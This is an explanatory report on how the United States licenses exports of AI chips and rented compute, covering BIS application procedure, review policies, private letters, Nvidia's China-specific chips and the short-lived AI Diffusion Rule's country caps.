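# Licensing AI chips and large training runs: how the rules are administered and how they fail

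## What is licensed, who decides, and how an application is handled

A compute licence is government permission to obtain, rent or use compute, the computing power that specialised chips in data centres supply and that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most capable of these chips to China, and it later extended the requirement to more countries and more kinds of customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is in charge. It is the part of the US Commerce Department that issues export licences for civilian goods with military uses. Researchers and some AI executives have also proposed licences for training very large AI models or for releasing them. These are still mostly proposals, so nearly all the practical experience comes from licensing chip exports.

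### Why governments license compute

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Data and algorithms cost almost nothing to copy, and people take their knowledge with them when they change employers. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects that have to cross a border to reach a foreign buyer. The leading chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a large training run needs thousands of them, so a serious buyer's orders are hard to hide. Nvidia and AMD design most of the chips that the US rules target, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, so a regulator can reach much of the market by imposing legal obligations on a handful of companies.

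Officials can also count compute. US export rules rate each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Adding up the scores gives a total for a data centre. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs, and the number of chips limits that total. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second could perform about 8.6 × 10^25 in a hundred days if they never stood idle. Real runs fall well short of this maximum, but an official who knows which chips a developer used, and when, can calculate an upper limit on the size of the run.

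The US government's stated reason for these controls is military. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argues that large amounts of compute allow a rival to train and run models that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. That concern is about how chips are used, but an export licence controls where they go, and a rival can use chips located outside its own country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how companies with headquarters in China, which could not lawfully buy the best chips, apparently could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere, while Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose to the top ranks of AI chip importers. BIS did not write an express licence requirement for data centres that rent out compute in this way until November 2026.

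### Three points at which a licence can apply

A license can first be required when chips are bought or exported. The seller usually applies, and officials ask who the buyer is and what the chips are for. They learn little about any particular AI model, which may not exist yet, and the same chips can be used for weather forecasting or weapons research.

A training licence would apply later, when a developer wants to start a run above a stated number of FLOP. It would cover domestic developers, who never need an export licence because they buy their chips at home. Officials would have to judge the developer's plans and security, because nobody can test a model before training it.

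Requiring a license at release would give officials a finished model to test, but by then the developer could already be using it internally, and thieves could have stolen it. The closest the United States has come to licensing models themselves is the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that the rule included controls on certain model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). Those were export controls, so they would not have stopped anyone from training or releasing a model in the United States, and BIS never enforced them.

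### One application, from registration to decision

Since November 2026, a US company has needed a licence to sell AI chips to a Malaysian-owned data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, part of the US export regulations, sets out the procedure for licence applications. Its time limits date from a 1995 executive order.

Within nine days of registering a complete application, BIS checks that the company has classified the goods correctly and asks for anything missing. In that time it can also approve the application, announce that it intends to deny it, or return it because the sale needs no licence. Otherwise it refers the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which have thirty days to recommend approval (with or without conditions) or denial. A department that recommends denial must cite a legal basis. If a department sends no reasoned recommendation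 within the thirty days, BIS treats it as having no objection. The departments can also waive their review for whole types of application.

If the departments all agree, the case goes no further. If they disagree, it goes to the Operating Committee, an interagency body. Its chair considers the departments' recommendations, can hear the applicant in person, and then decides alone. A department that objects to the decision can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which votes by majority, then to the Export Administration Review Board under the Commerce Secretary, and finally to the President. The head of the appealing department must sign the higher appeals. Only government departments can use this route; an applicant can appeal only after a final denial.

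| Stage | Who decides or acts | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Agency review | Defense, Energy, State | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | The chair | 14 | 53 |
| Time to appeal | Any dissenting department | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 | 69 |
| Time to appeal | Head of a dissenting department | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote | 11 | 85 |
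| Time to appeal to the President | Head of a dissenting department | 5 | 90 |

The stages add up to 90 days, by which time BIS must resolve the application or refer it to the President. Most cases should be settled before they are escalated that far. In *Export Controls* (2025), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, officials from the reviewing departments admitted that they had sometimes recommended denial just to trigger the dispute process, which gave them information about the buyer that they could not easily get from BIS's systems. A count of escalated cases will therefore overstate how often the departments really disagree.

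An application can also lawfully take longer than 90 days, because several events stop the clock:

- The applicant is answering questions or considering conditions that BIS has proposed.
- US officials are carrying out a pre-licence check on the buyer abroad.
- The State Department is asking a foreign government for assurances about how the buyer will use the goods.
- An international arrangement requires consultation with other governments.
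- The law requires notice to Congress before BIS issues the licence.

Some of these pauses have conditions. For example, a pre-licence check pauses the 90-day period only if officials request it within five days of deciding that they need it. If the buyer or the host government prevents the check, BIS takes that into account in its decision.

The procedure does not grant a licence automatically when officials miss a deadline. More than half of the exporters who answered the survey in *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported average reviews of over 180 days.

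An approved licence covers only the goods, parties and uses that the applicant described, subject to any conditions. BIS can revoke the licence without notice, and a false statement in the application makes the licence void from the day of issue. If BIS intends to deny an application, it first sends the applicant a letter giving the legal basis, the reasons as far as national security allows, and any changes that might make approval possible. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS says it has changed its mind, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the letter, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal.

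The third outcome is return without action. BIS returns an application, without judging the sale itself, when it contains a serious deficiency that BIS could not correct. If the company resubmits, *Part 750* treats the file as a new application and restarts the processing time, so a company can wait for months without being refused and still have to start again.

The committees that decide cases may apply rules that come from elsewhere in government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November 2026 rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Neither body is a regular reviewer of licence applications.

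### Exceptions, review policies and private letters

Many exports of controlled goods skip these stages under a licence exception, a standing permission to ship without an individual licence if the exporter meets set conditions. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) explains two exceptions that BIS offered at the time for less powerful chips outside data centres. One required an exporter to China to notify BIS and wait 25 days for clearance. The other covered exports to a different group of countries and required no notice.

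A validated end user is a buyer whom BIS has cleared in advance to receive controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. BIS created a version of this status for data centres and abolished it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Entity List, by contrast, names foreign organisations that the government considers a security risk. Exports to them need a licence, which BIS usually refuses.

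For sales that need a licence, the review policy sets officials' starting point. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant shows strong reason to grant the licence, while under case-by-case review they weigh each application with no presumption either way. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the presumption of denial had applied to high-end AI chips for China since 2022, which made a licence legally possible but unlikely in practice.

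In January 2026 BIS switched to case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, if the exporter certifies a list of facts about supply, testing and security. Under the notice in the Federal Register (2026), an H200 sent from the United States to a customer in Shanghai can qualify for case-by-case review, but the same chip sent to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country still faces a presumption of denial. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year, because firms are more willing to apply when they have a real chance. A low number of refusals under a presumption of denial may therefore only mean that few firms applied.

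BIS can also impose a licence requirement by sending a specific company a private "is informed" letter. In the letter, BIS warns that certain exports carry an unacceptable risk, for example that the goods will end up with a forbidden user. The company then needs a licence for those exports, even though no published rule requires one. According to Miller & Chevalier's *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China* (2025), the senior BIS official for export administration, or a designee, issues these letters.

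In the best-known case, from April 2025, BIS apparently used letters to Nvidia and AMD to stop unlicensed sales of the H20 and equivalent chips to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the earlier limits. It expected the restriction to cost it $5.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025).

Speed is the main attraction of letters when officials fear that buyers are stockpiling. But letters leave companies in the same market under different obligations. When BIS had to clarify in May 2026 that its rules covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, an Nvidia official said that nothing had changed for Nvidia, because BIS had already told the company this by letter, according to Quartz (2026). A competitor without a letter had only the unclear public text. US law also lets BIS issue export rules without prior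 notice and comment, so using a letter does not necessarily deprive the public of a consultation.

The main dates so far:

- October 2022: BIS introduces the first broad controls on advanced AI chips for China.
- October 2023: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revises and extends them.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme.
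- April 2025: Nvidia and AMD learn that they need licences to sell the H20 and similar chips to China.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 2026: BIS adopts case-by-case review for H200-class chips going to China.
- May 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences, as they have since November 2023.
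- November 2026: BIS extends licensing to rented compute and to chips for five more countries, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Two kinds of error and four design choices

A licensing office can err by granting a licence that leads to harm, or by refusing or delaying one that would have done none. With the same staff and information, a stricter office makes the first error less often and the second more often.

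To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose 20 out of 1,000 applications would lead to harm. A review that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly stops 10 per cent of the others lets 2 harmful sales through and blocks 98 harmless ones. A stricter review that catches 95 per cent and wrongly stops 20 per cent lets 1 through and blocks 196. The stricter review is worthwhile only if one harmful sale does more damage than 98 harmless ones do good, which can't be determined from licensing statistics. Better information about buyers can reduce both kinds of error.

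Evidence on both errors, granting harmful licences and obstructing harmless sales, is hard to interpret. On harmful grants, Defense Department officials pointed GAO to seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had agreed. BIS acknowledged doing so for five and called the conditions redundant or irrelevant. GAO recommended consultation before any such change, but it did not trace harm to those licences. On harmless sales, 54 per cent of respondents told CSIS that they had lost business because of delays. That survey drew on only 31 firms, which CSIS reached through industry associations, and it could not separate sales to allies from sales to countries of concern. It is decent evidence that delay is expensive for exporters, but it does not show whether the delayed sales were harmless.

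Four design choices largely determine how often a regime makes each error, and at what cost. Criteria are the tests an application has to meet, which can be as mechanical as a TPP score or as open as "national security". Discretion is the room a rule leaves officials to use their own judgement. It helps officials handle cases the drafters did not foresee, but it also gives companies a reason to court them. Economists call it capture when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates.

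Limiting the number of licences makes each one valuable. The holder's gain from that limit is called a scarcity rent, and spending money or effort to win it, rather than to produce something, is called rent-seeking. A government can try to collect part of the gain by charging fees for licences or auctioning them.

Enforcement capacity is the staff, money and legal reach to find out what happens after approval. The main risk is diversion, the movement of goods to a buyer or use that the rules forbid. BIS looks for diversion through end-use checks, which are inspections made before or after shipment to see whether the stated user has the goods and is using them as stated. These checks require inspectors who can reach the site and a host government willing to let them in.

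## The case for judging each application on its merits

Two orders for the same thousand chips can carry very different risks. A weather service that runs its own data centre is a safer customer than a trading company that opened last month and has nowhere to install the chips. The chips' total processing performance (TPP) is the same in both cases, so a rule based only on the chip must either block both orders or allow both. Defenders of case-by-case review, including officials who run US export controls, therefore argue that someone has to examine the buyer.

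### Buyers, secret evidence and conditions

Officials who judge applications individually can use secret information about buyers. BIS writes "bona fides" reports on the risk that a foreign company will misuse goods or pass them on, and according to GAO it keeps them on a classified website. An official can refuse a sale because intelligence suggests that the buyer supplies the Chinese army. Putting the same information in a published rule would reveal it, and the buyer could then set up a new company under another name.

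Case-by-case review also lets officials attach conditions to a licence, such as a cap on quantity, a ban on resale, a named site or regular reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). According to the bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, Korean and Taiwanese companies used to be able to bring US chip-making equipment into their factories in China without individual licences, but BIS now requires licences and uses them to control the factories' capacity and level of technology. A ban could have shut down factories that belong to companies in friendly countries, while the old arrangement gave BIS less say over upgrades.

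When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the chip rules in 2023, it defended "focused controls" by arguing that they let civilian trade continue, though it accepted that they can be more complex than restrictions on a whole country. It also conceded that China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian companies share technology with the armed forces, makes it much harder to tell which sales will stay civilian.

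That is a large concession, because judging a buyer on its merits requires reliable information about the buyer, and officials seldom get it by visiting. BIS completed 54 pre-licence checks in fiscal 2025 and processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025, which is about one check for every 565 applications. Most applications have nothing to do with AI chips and many need no visit, but with so few checks, officials nearly always judge a buyer from documents, watch lists and intelligence.

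What counts as merit can also change with the government. BIS says in the same annual report that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, mostly for the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and the telecoms company Huawei. In the last three quarters of 2025, BIS granted 16. If the first figure covers four years, the monthly rate fell by a factor of about 25. BIS published the comparison partly to criticise the previous administration, and did not say how many companies applied in each period. Still, the buyers themselves are unlikely to have changed that much.

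### How chip designers respond to a published limit

Companies told BIS in comments on the 2022 rules that their compliance programmes made further controls unnecessary. BIS replied that such programmes are "designed to follow the rules as they are written". A company can comply with a technical limit and still sell something very close to what officials wanted to stop, and Nvidia's product line for China is the standard example.

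The October 2022 rule required a licence only if a chip had both a performance score of at least 4,800 and an interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips, of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. Within about a month Nvidia had a substitute for Chinese customers, the A800, which did arithmetic as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It later made the H800 in the same way from the more powerful H100. Exporters could ship the A800 and H800 to China without a licence.

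The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a year to respond. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), it announced that it was dropping interconnect bandwidth as a test, so a total processing performance (TPP) score of 4,800 would be enough to require a licence. It also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this test, a designer could split a powerful chip into smaller ones that each scored under 4,800, and a buyer could recover the performance by ordering more of them. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 and an area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 6, which is over the new limit of 5.92.

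According to Export Compliance Daily, officials said the density test would catch the A800 and H800. Dropping the bandwidth test would have caught both chips anyway, because their scores had stayed above 4,800.

BIS also created a band just below the licensing limits in which exporters had to notify it first. For data-centre chips going to China, the scheme from November 2023 was:

| TPP | Performance density | What the exporter needed |
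|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Notice to BIS |
| 1,600 to just under 4,800 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Notice to BIS |

Nvidia's next model for China, the H20, fell outside every row. The usual figure for its speed is about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under 2,400. Because the chip is large, its density is only about 2.9, so the notice requirement for chips with lower scores did not apply either.

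The limits greatly reduced the performance available to Nvidia's customers. Mobile World Live's *Nvidia to write off $5.5B as US expands chip curbs* cites analyst Richard Windsor's estimate that the H20 has about 14 per cent of the computing throughput of Nvidia's high-end chip. But TPP measures only arithmetic. Running a large model also depends on how quickly a chip can fetch data from its memory, which the 2023 tests did not cover, and building a supercomputer depends on the links between chips, which BIS had just stopped testing.

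A filing by Nvidia (2025) shows that the licence requirement of April 2025 covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. So about 17 months after the 2023 rule took effect, officials returned to a characteristic they had dropped from that rule. They later agreed to license the H20 in return for a share of Nvidia's revenue.

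This history supports discretion, though less directly than its defenders sometimes suggest. Companies can design a chip to fall just under a numerical threshold faster than BIS can rewrite the rule. It is harder to design around an official who examines the whole chip, including its memory and its links to other chips. But officials review a sale only if the exporter has to apply for a licence, and no exporter had to apply to sell an H20 in 2024. Discretion therefore helps only if the licence requirement covers chips well below the performance that worries officials, and if they approve harmless sales quickly. BIS tried this with the notice band, but the band did not reach low enough to cover the H20.

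The alternative is to wait for a worrying chip to appear and then restrict it by private letter, as BIS apparently did with the H20. That is expensive for companies that relied on the published text. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter and a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports* (2025) called the product line "essentially useless" after the change. Some officials might welcome the uncertainty because it gives companies less reason to design products just below the limit, but it also gives them less reason to invest in products that would have been harmless.

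### An experiment with inspectors in Gujarat

None of this shows that officials judge cases well when they are free to. The best test comes from pollution control in India. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, which had strict emission limits and too few inspectors to enforce them everywhere. The regulator could order a plant to close or cut off its electricity, and its officials chose which plants to visit.

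The experiment covered 960 heavily polluting plants in three districts between 2009 and 2011. The researchers randomly assigned about half to receive extra inspections. According to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, each plant in this group was certain to be inspected in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of inspection in each later quarter, or about three inspections a year on average. The plants had averaged about 1.2 inspections in the year before the study. Officials had no say in which plants got the extra inspections.

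The researchers also needed to know that officials treated the same violation the same way in both groups. According to the *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), the officials who decided on punishments did not know which group an inspection report came from, and a statistical test found no sign that they favoured either.

Doubling the inspections raised compliance only slightly. The supplement shows that somewhat more pollution readings fell under the legal limit, a result significant only at the 10 per cent level. When the researchers repeated the test with hypothetical limits set at several times the legal one, they found no significant effect. The extra inspections may have pushed some borderline plants into compliance, but they did not detectably change the number of very dirty ones.

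Duflo and colleagues think that poor targeting explains this, because the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the ones that officials chose. When officials chose, they focused heavily on plants they suspected. Half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those that officials expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The researchers then modeled the regulator's choices and simulated other policies. In the simulation, inspections that officials assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

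The threefold figure depends on the model, which assumes that officials choose inspections to reduce pollution as much as possible. The model therefore doesn't cover officials who want to please a company or a minister. The finding that random visits turned up fewer extreme violators does not depend on that assumption, and it is good evidence that these officials knew something useful about the plants.

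Their discretion was narrower than a licensing officer's, however. The law fixed how much pollution was acceptable, and the experiment varied only who decided where to inspect. This supports letting BIS choose which buyers to check and which export license applications to read closely, but it is much weaker evidence for letting officials decide how much risk is acceptable.

Gujarat's officials also had many chances to correct a mistake. The supplement follows one plant from September 2008 to June 2009. After an inspection, the regulator ordered the plant to close, and the plant installed equipment. Inspectors returned twice and were not satisfied, and the regulator ordered a second closure. The plant then changed its production process, and the regulator let it reopen after another visit. By contrast, a licensing officer usually makes one decision, after which the chips are in another country.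 Duflo and colleagues found that even with all its visits, Gujarat's regulator had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would have reduced emissions.

### Several agencies reviewing one case

The US has several departments judge the same application to protect against bad judgement. Commerce works with exporters every day, Defense is most concerned with military use, Energy runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and State has to deal with the diplomatic consequences. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and a CIA centre on weapons proliferation also have non-voting seats on the Operating Committee, so military and intelligence staff can give their views when the departments disagree.

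Several reviewers could catch harmful sales that one reviewer would miss. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four reviewers misses 30 per cent of harmful sales, and that their mistakes are independent. All four will then miss only 0.3^4, or about 0.8 per cent, of harmful sales. But there will also be more disputes. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5 per cent of harmless sales, at least one will object to 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19 per cent, and those cases go to committee.

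The calculation fails if the mistakes are not independent. Four reviewers who lack the same damaging report will all miss the same sale, and adding a fifth who also lacks it will not help. So it matters a great deal whether reviewers can see the evidence.

GAO found in 2025 that reviewers in the other departments often could not easily see information about buyers. BIS processes applications in an unclassified system, while the other departments use Defense's classified one. The bona fides reports are on a separate site, which only a limited number of staff at Defense and Energy can access. Energy officials told GAO that they did not always know a report on a buyer existed, so they did not know to search for it. BIS sent further information by classified email only when the departments disagreed, which helps explain why some reviewers recommended denial just to start a dispute.

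BIS acknowledged that no single system held everything the reviewers needed. It suggested a shared portal for classified files and said that improving the Defense system was Defense's responsibility. GAO relied largely on interviews for this finding and did not estimate how many decisions better access would have changed.

The departments also use conditions to settle their disagreements. Defense might drop its objection to a sale if the licence forbids the buyer to pass the technology on to China. This arrangement works only if BIS includes the condition in the licence it issues, and Defense told GAO that seven licences lacked agreed conditions.

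BIS admitted removing conditions from five licences. It said that the conditions on three repeated promises the exporter had already made, and that those on the other two concerned goods or uses that were not part of the application or did not apply to the sale. BIS relied on a memorandum it had sent to the departments in 2014, which aimed to stop reviewers from filling licences with restatements of the regulations because these had confused exporters. Defense replied that the memorandum was outdated and did not allow BIS to act alone.

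BIS may well have been right to remove each condition, but the more serious problem is that nobody told Defense. Its officials noticed the conditions had gone only because they were searching old licences for precedents while reviewing new applications. A department can't appeal against a change it doesn't know about. If reviewers come to expect conditions to be removed without notice, they have a reason to insist on refusal where they would once have accepted a conditional approval.

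BIS said it had agreed in 2023 to stop removing conditions that conflicted with the memorandum and to send such cases to the dispute process. GAO was not convinced this would help, because Defense said the seven cases had already been through that process. Commerce accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, including easier access to files. In December 2025 it told GAO it did not plan to respond further, and GAO still lists all four as open.

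### What discretion needs in order to work

Officials who decide cases individually need enough expertise to question what applicants tell them. This is difficult with AI chips, because the companies know the technology best. The 2022 rule measured performance in "operations", a term that one commenter said the industry didn't define consistently. BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and rewrote it with help from a technical advisory committee, a type of body that includes industry experts. Taking that help was sensible, but an office without its own engineers can't tell good technical advice from lobbying.

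Licensing officials also need to record their reasons, for approvals as well as refusals. Gujarat's regulator has to document every action it takes against a plant, and its records are dated and often refer to one another. These records let Duflo and colleagues reconstruct what officials had known and done. In the United States, a commenter on the 2022 rules asked that any release of licensing data include pending cases, applications returned without action and licences with restrictive conditions. BIS answered that the law generally requires it to keep licensing information confidential unless release is in the national interest. Protecting trade secrets is a fair reason to keep files from the public, but a weaker reason to keep them from auditors or from researchers with security clearance.

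On paper, appeals work reasonably well for departments and for companies that have been refused a licence. Competitors and the public generally do not know when a licence has been approved, so only the reviewing departments can object to an approval. Their access to the files and to the final text of the licence therefore matters more than it would in a public process.

Feedback on past decisions is the hardest thing to supply. If BIS checks only the buyers it already suspects, it will learn little about the ones it wrongly trusted. In Gujarat, the random inspections were worse than the officials' own choices at finding extreme violators, but without them nobody could have measured how good those choices were. A licensing office could likewise let its staff choose most end-use checks and draw a small share at random from all approved licences. If the random checks turned up diversion nearly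 as often as the chosen ones, the office would know that its judgement of buyers added very little.

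## The case for fixed thresholds and quotas

If officials' judgement of buyers adds very little, a licensing office could decide most cases by publishing a compute limit and approving every order below it. Supporters of fixed rules accept that some harmless orders will exceed the limit, but they think this does less harm than making every buyer wait for an official's opinion.

Companies that have to plan ahead gain the most from fixed thresholds and quotas. A data centre takes years to finance and build, and lenders want to know that the chips will arrive. If a published table lists a company's allowance for 2027, the company can sign a power contract in 2025. Relying on case-by-case review is much riskier, as Nvidia found when a private letter stopped its H20 sales. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress also required BIS's rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely".

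Fixed rules also leave officials with few favours to sell, because they must approve every order under a limit and refuse every order over it. Companies will still lobby over the limit itself, but it usually applies to their competitors as well. Outsiders can also check the result more easily. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally keeps licensing data confidential, but for the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 it set up a public dashboard of each country's cap and the amount licensed so far (BIS, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025).

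Finally, fixed thresholds take fewer staff to administer than case-by-case review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office receives 1,000 applications a year and spends 20 hours on each, for a total of 20,000 hours, or about twelve full-time employees. If an exception for small orders turns 900 of the applications into notices that take half an hour each, the total falls to 2,450 hours. The office could then use some of the time saved to examine the 100 large orders much more closely.

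### The country groups and caps of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before President Biden left office. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) ranks it among his administration's most ambitious economic and technology policies. The rule is also the most detailed attempt so far to ration compute through published numerical limits.

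The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) begins by requiring a licence for advanced AI chips sent to any country in the world. It then relaxes the requirement according to where the buyer is located and has its headquarters:

- Companies from 18 allied countries and territories, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, could generally buy without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain rules on resale and on renting out compute.
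- For countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, and for Macau, BIS kept its existing presumption of denial.
- Buyers everywhere else could have small orders without a licence and larger ones under a national cap.

Law firms soon called these groups tiers. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* refers to the allies as Tier 1 and the capped countries as Tier 2.

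BIS set the cap at 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The cap therefore comes to 790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the same figure and adds that a government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security.

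| Limit for buyers in capped countries | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap with a US agreement | 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One nationally validated company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

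BIS would review licence applications with a presumption of approval until a country had used up its cap, and would refuse them after that. Every application needed a firm purchase order, and licences generally ran for one year, which made it harder for a company to reserve part of the cap without buying anything. Chips that broke or left the country stopped counting towards the cap.

The rule was unclear about the period this limit covered. One passage sets the 790 million as a cumulative total for the period to the end of 2027. Another has BIS measure progress by adding up the chips licensed "in a given calendar year". If the count had restarted each January, a country could have received 150,000 H100s instead of 50,000. The White House's figure fits the stricter reading, but the ambiguity would have mattered to a company deciding whether to build.

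### Validated end users

A data-centre company could avoid the country cap by becoming a validated end user. The Bureau of Industry and Security had opened this status to data centres three months before the Diffusion Rule, promising "quick and reliable" exports to the companies it cleared (*Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, 2024). The rule then split the status into universal and national versions.

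Companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies were eligible for universal status. A single authorisation let such a company build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries and Macau, if it gave BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new site. The company could place no more than 25 per cent of its AI compute outside the allied group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States.

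For example, an American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep 500,000 of them in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 outside the allied group, with at most 70,000 in any one country, such as Brazil. Those 70,000 chips are more than Brazil's national cap, but they would not have counted towards it. A rival with 50,000 chips could have placed only 3,500 in Brazil under the same status. Percentage limits have the advantage of growing with the industry, but they give the largest companies the largest allowances.

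National status was open to companies from almost any country without an arms embargo. Each company received a separate allocation for each country, and this allocation rose on a published schedule from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. BIS chose the figures to keep these companies' clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need.

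Applicants for validation had to meet requirements on ownership, staff, supply chains and cybersecurity, including FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services. They also had to pass what BIS called an "intensive application process", with review by several departments. By 2027 one validated company could have installed more than six times as many chips in a country as all the buyers under the national cap together. The rule's most valuable permission therefore depended on officials' judgement, so the claim that fixed rules leave officials with little to sell holds only for the rule's lower limits.

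### Why BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule

BIS gave companies 120 days to prepare, which put the deadline in May 2025, under a new president. Just before the deadline, BIS told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The firm's later account mentions protests from industry and from US allies and partners.

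SIA (2025), the trade association of US semiconductor companies, objected that BIS had written the rule without formally consulting the industry. It called the approach "poorly calibrated" and argued that BIS had ignored data and market realities. BIS invited comments during the 120 days, after it had already written the caps into the rule.

SIA also rejected BIS's assurance that the rule would not affect most AI technology. BIS had a point, since few buyers want 50,000 chips and it would probably have refused few sales. But SIA had a point too, since even a German company had to give the seller a certificate before its first shipment. The rule therefore created paperwork for many sales that nobody considered dangerous.

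Defenders at the White House argued that the caps were generous because 50,000 chips would be enough for a country's government, hospitals and local businesses, and companies that wanted more could apply for validation. That is plausible for most countries. It is harder to defend giving India the same default cap as Iceland, which has fewer than half a million people. The list of allies also divided the European Union by including Germany but not Poland or Portugal. An office that judges cases individually could have accounted for these differences. BIS could also have done so with a formula based on population or economic output, though every government would then have argued about it.

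The episode also weakens the argument from predictability, because a published schedule helps an investor only if the next government is likely to keep it. BIS had published figures covering three years, and they lasted four months. The rule's text then stayed in the regulations for another 18 months after BIS said it would not enforce it. According to Morrison Foerster, companies were unsure during this time whether parts of the rule that restated older guidance were still valid.

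BIS never enforced the rule, so arguments about its effects, both for and against, are still predictions. There is no data on how quickly countries would have used up their caps or how many buyers would have cheated.

### A fixed trigger and case-by-case review

In November 2026 BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and replaced it. Under the new rule, a seller needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies from restricted countries. The restricted countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, which include China. A company counts as being from one of these countries if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites the news site TechCrunch's calculation that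 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 750 H100s.

The threshold determines only who has to apply. Officials then review each application case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Under the Diffusion Rule, buyers could expect approval below the cap and refusal above it. Under the new rule, a data centre operator that supplies 20 million TPP to a Chinese customer knows it needs a licence but can't calculate whether it will get one.

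BIS had combined numbers and discretion in a similar way in January 2026. Under its notice in the Federal Register (2026), a chip can qualify for case-by-case review for export to China if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A chip above either limit still faces a presumption of denial.

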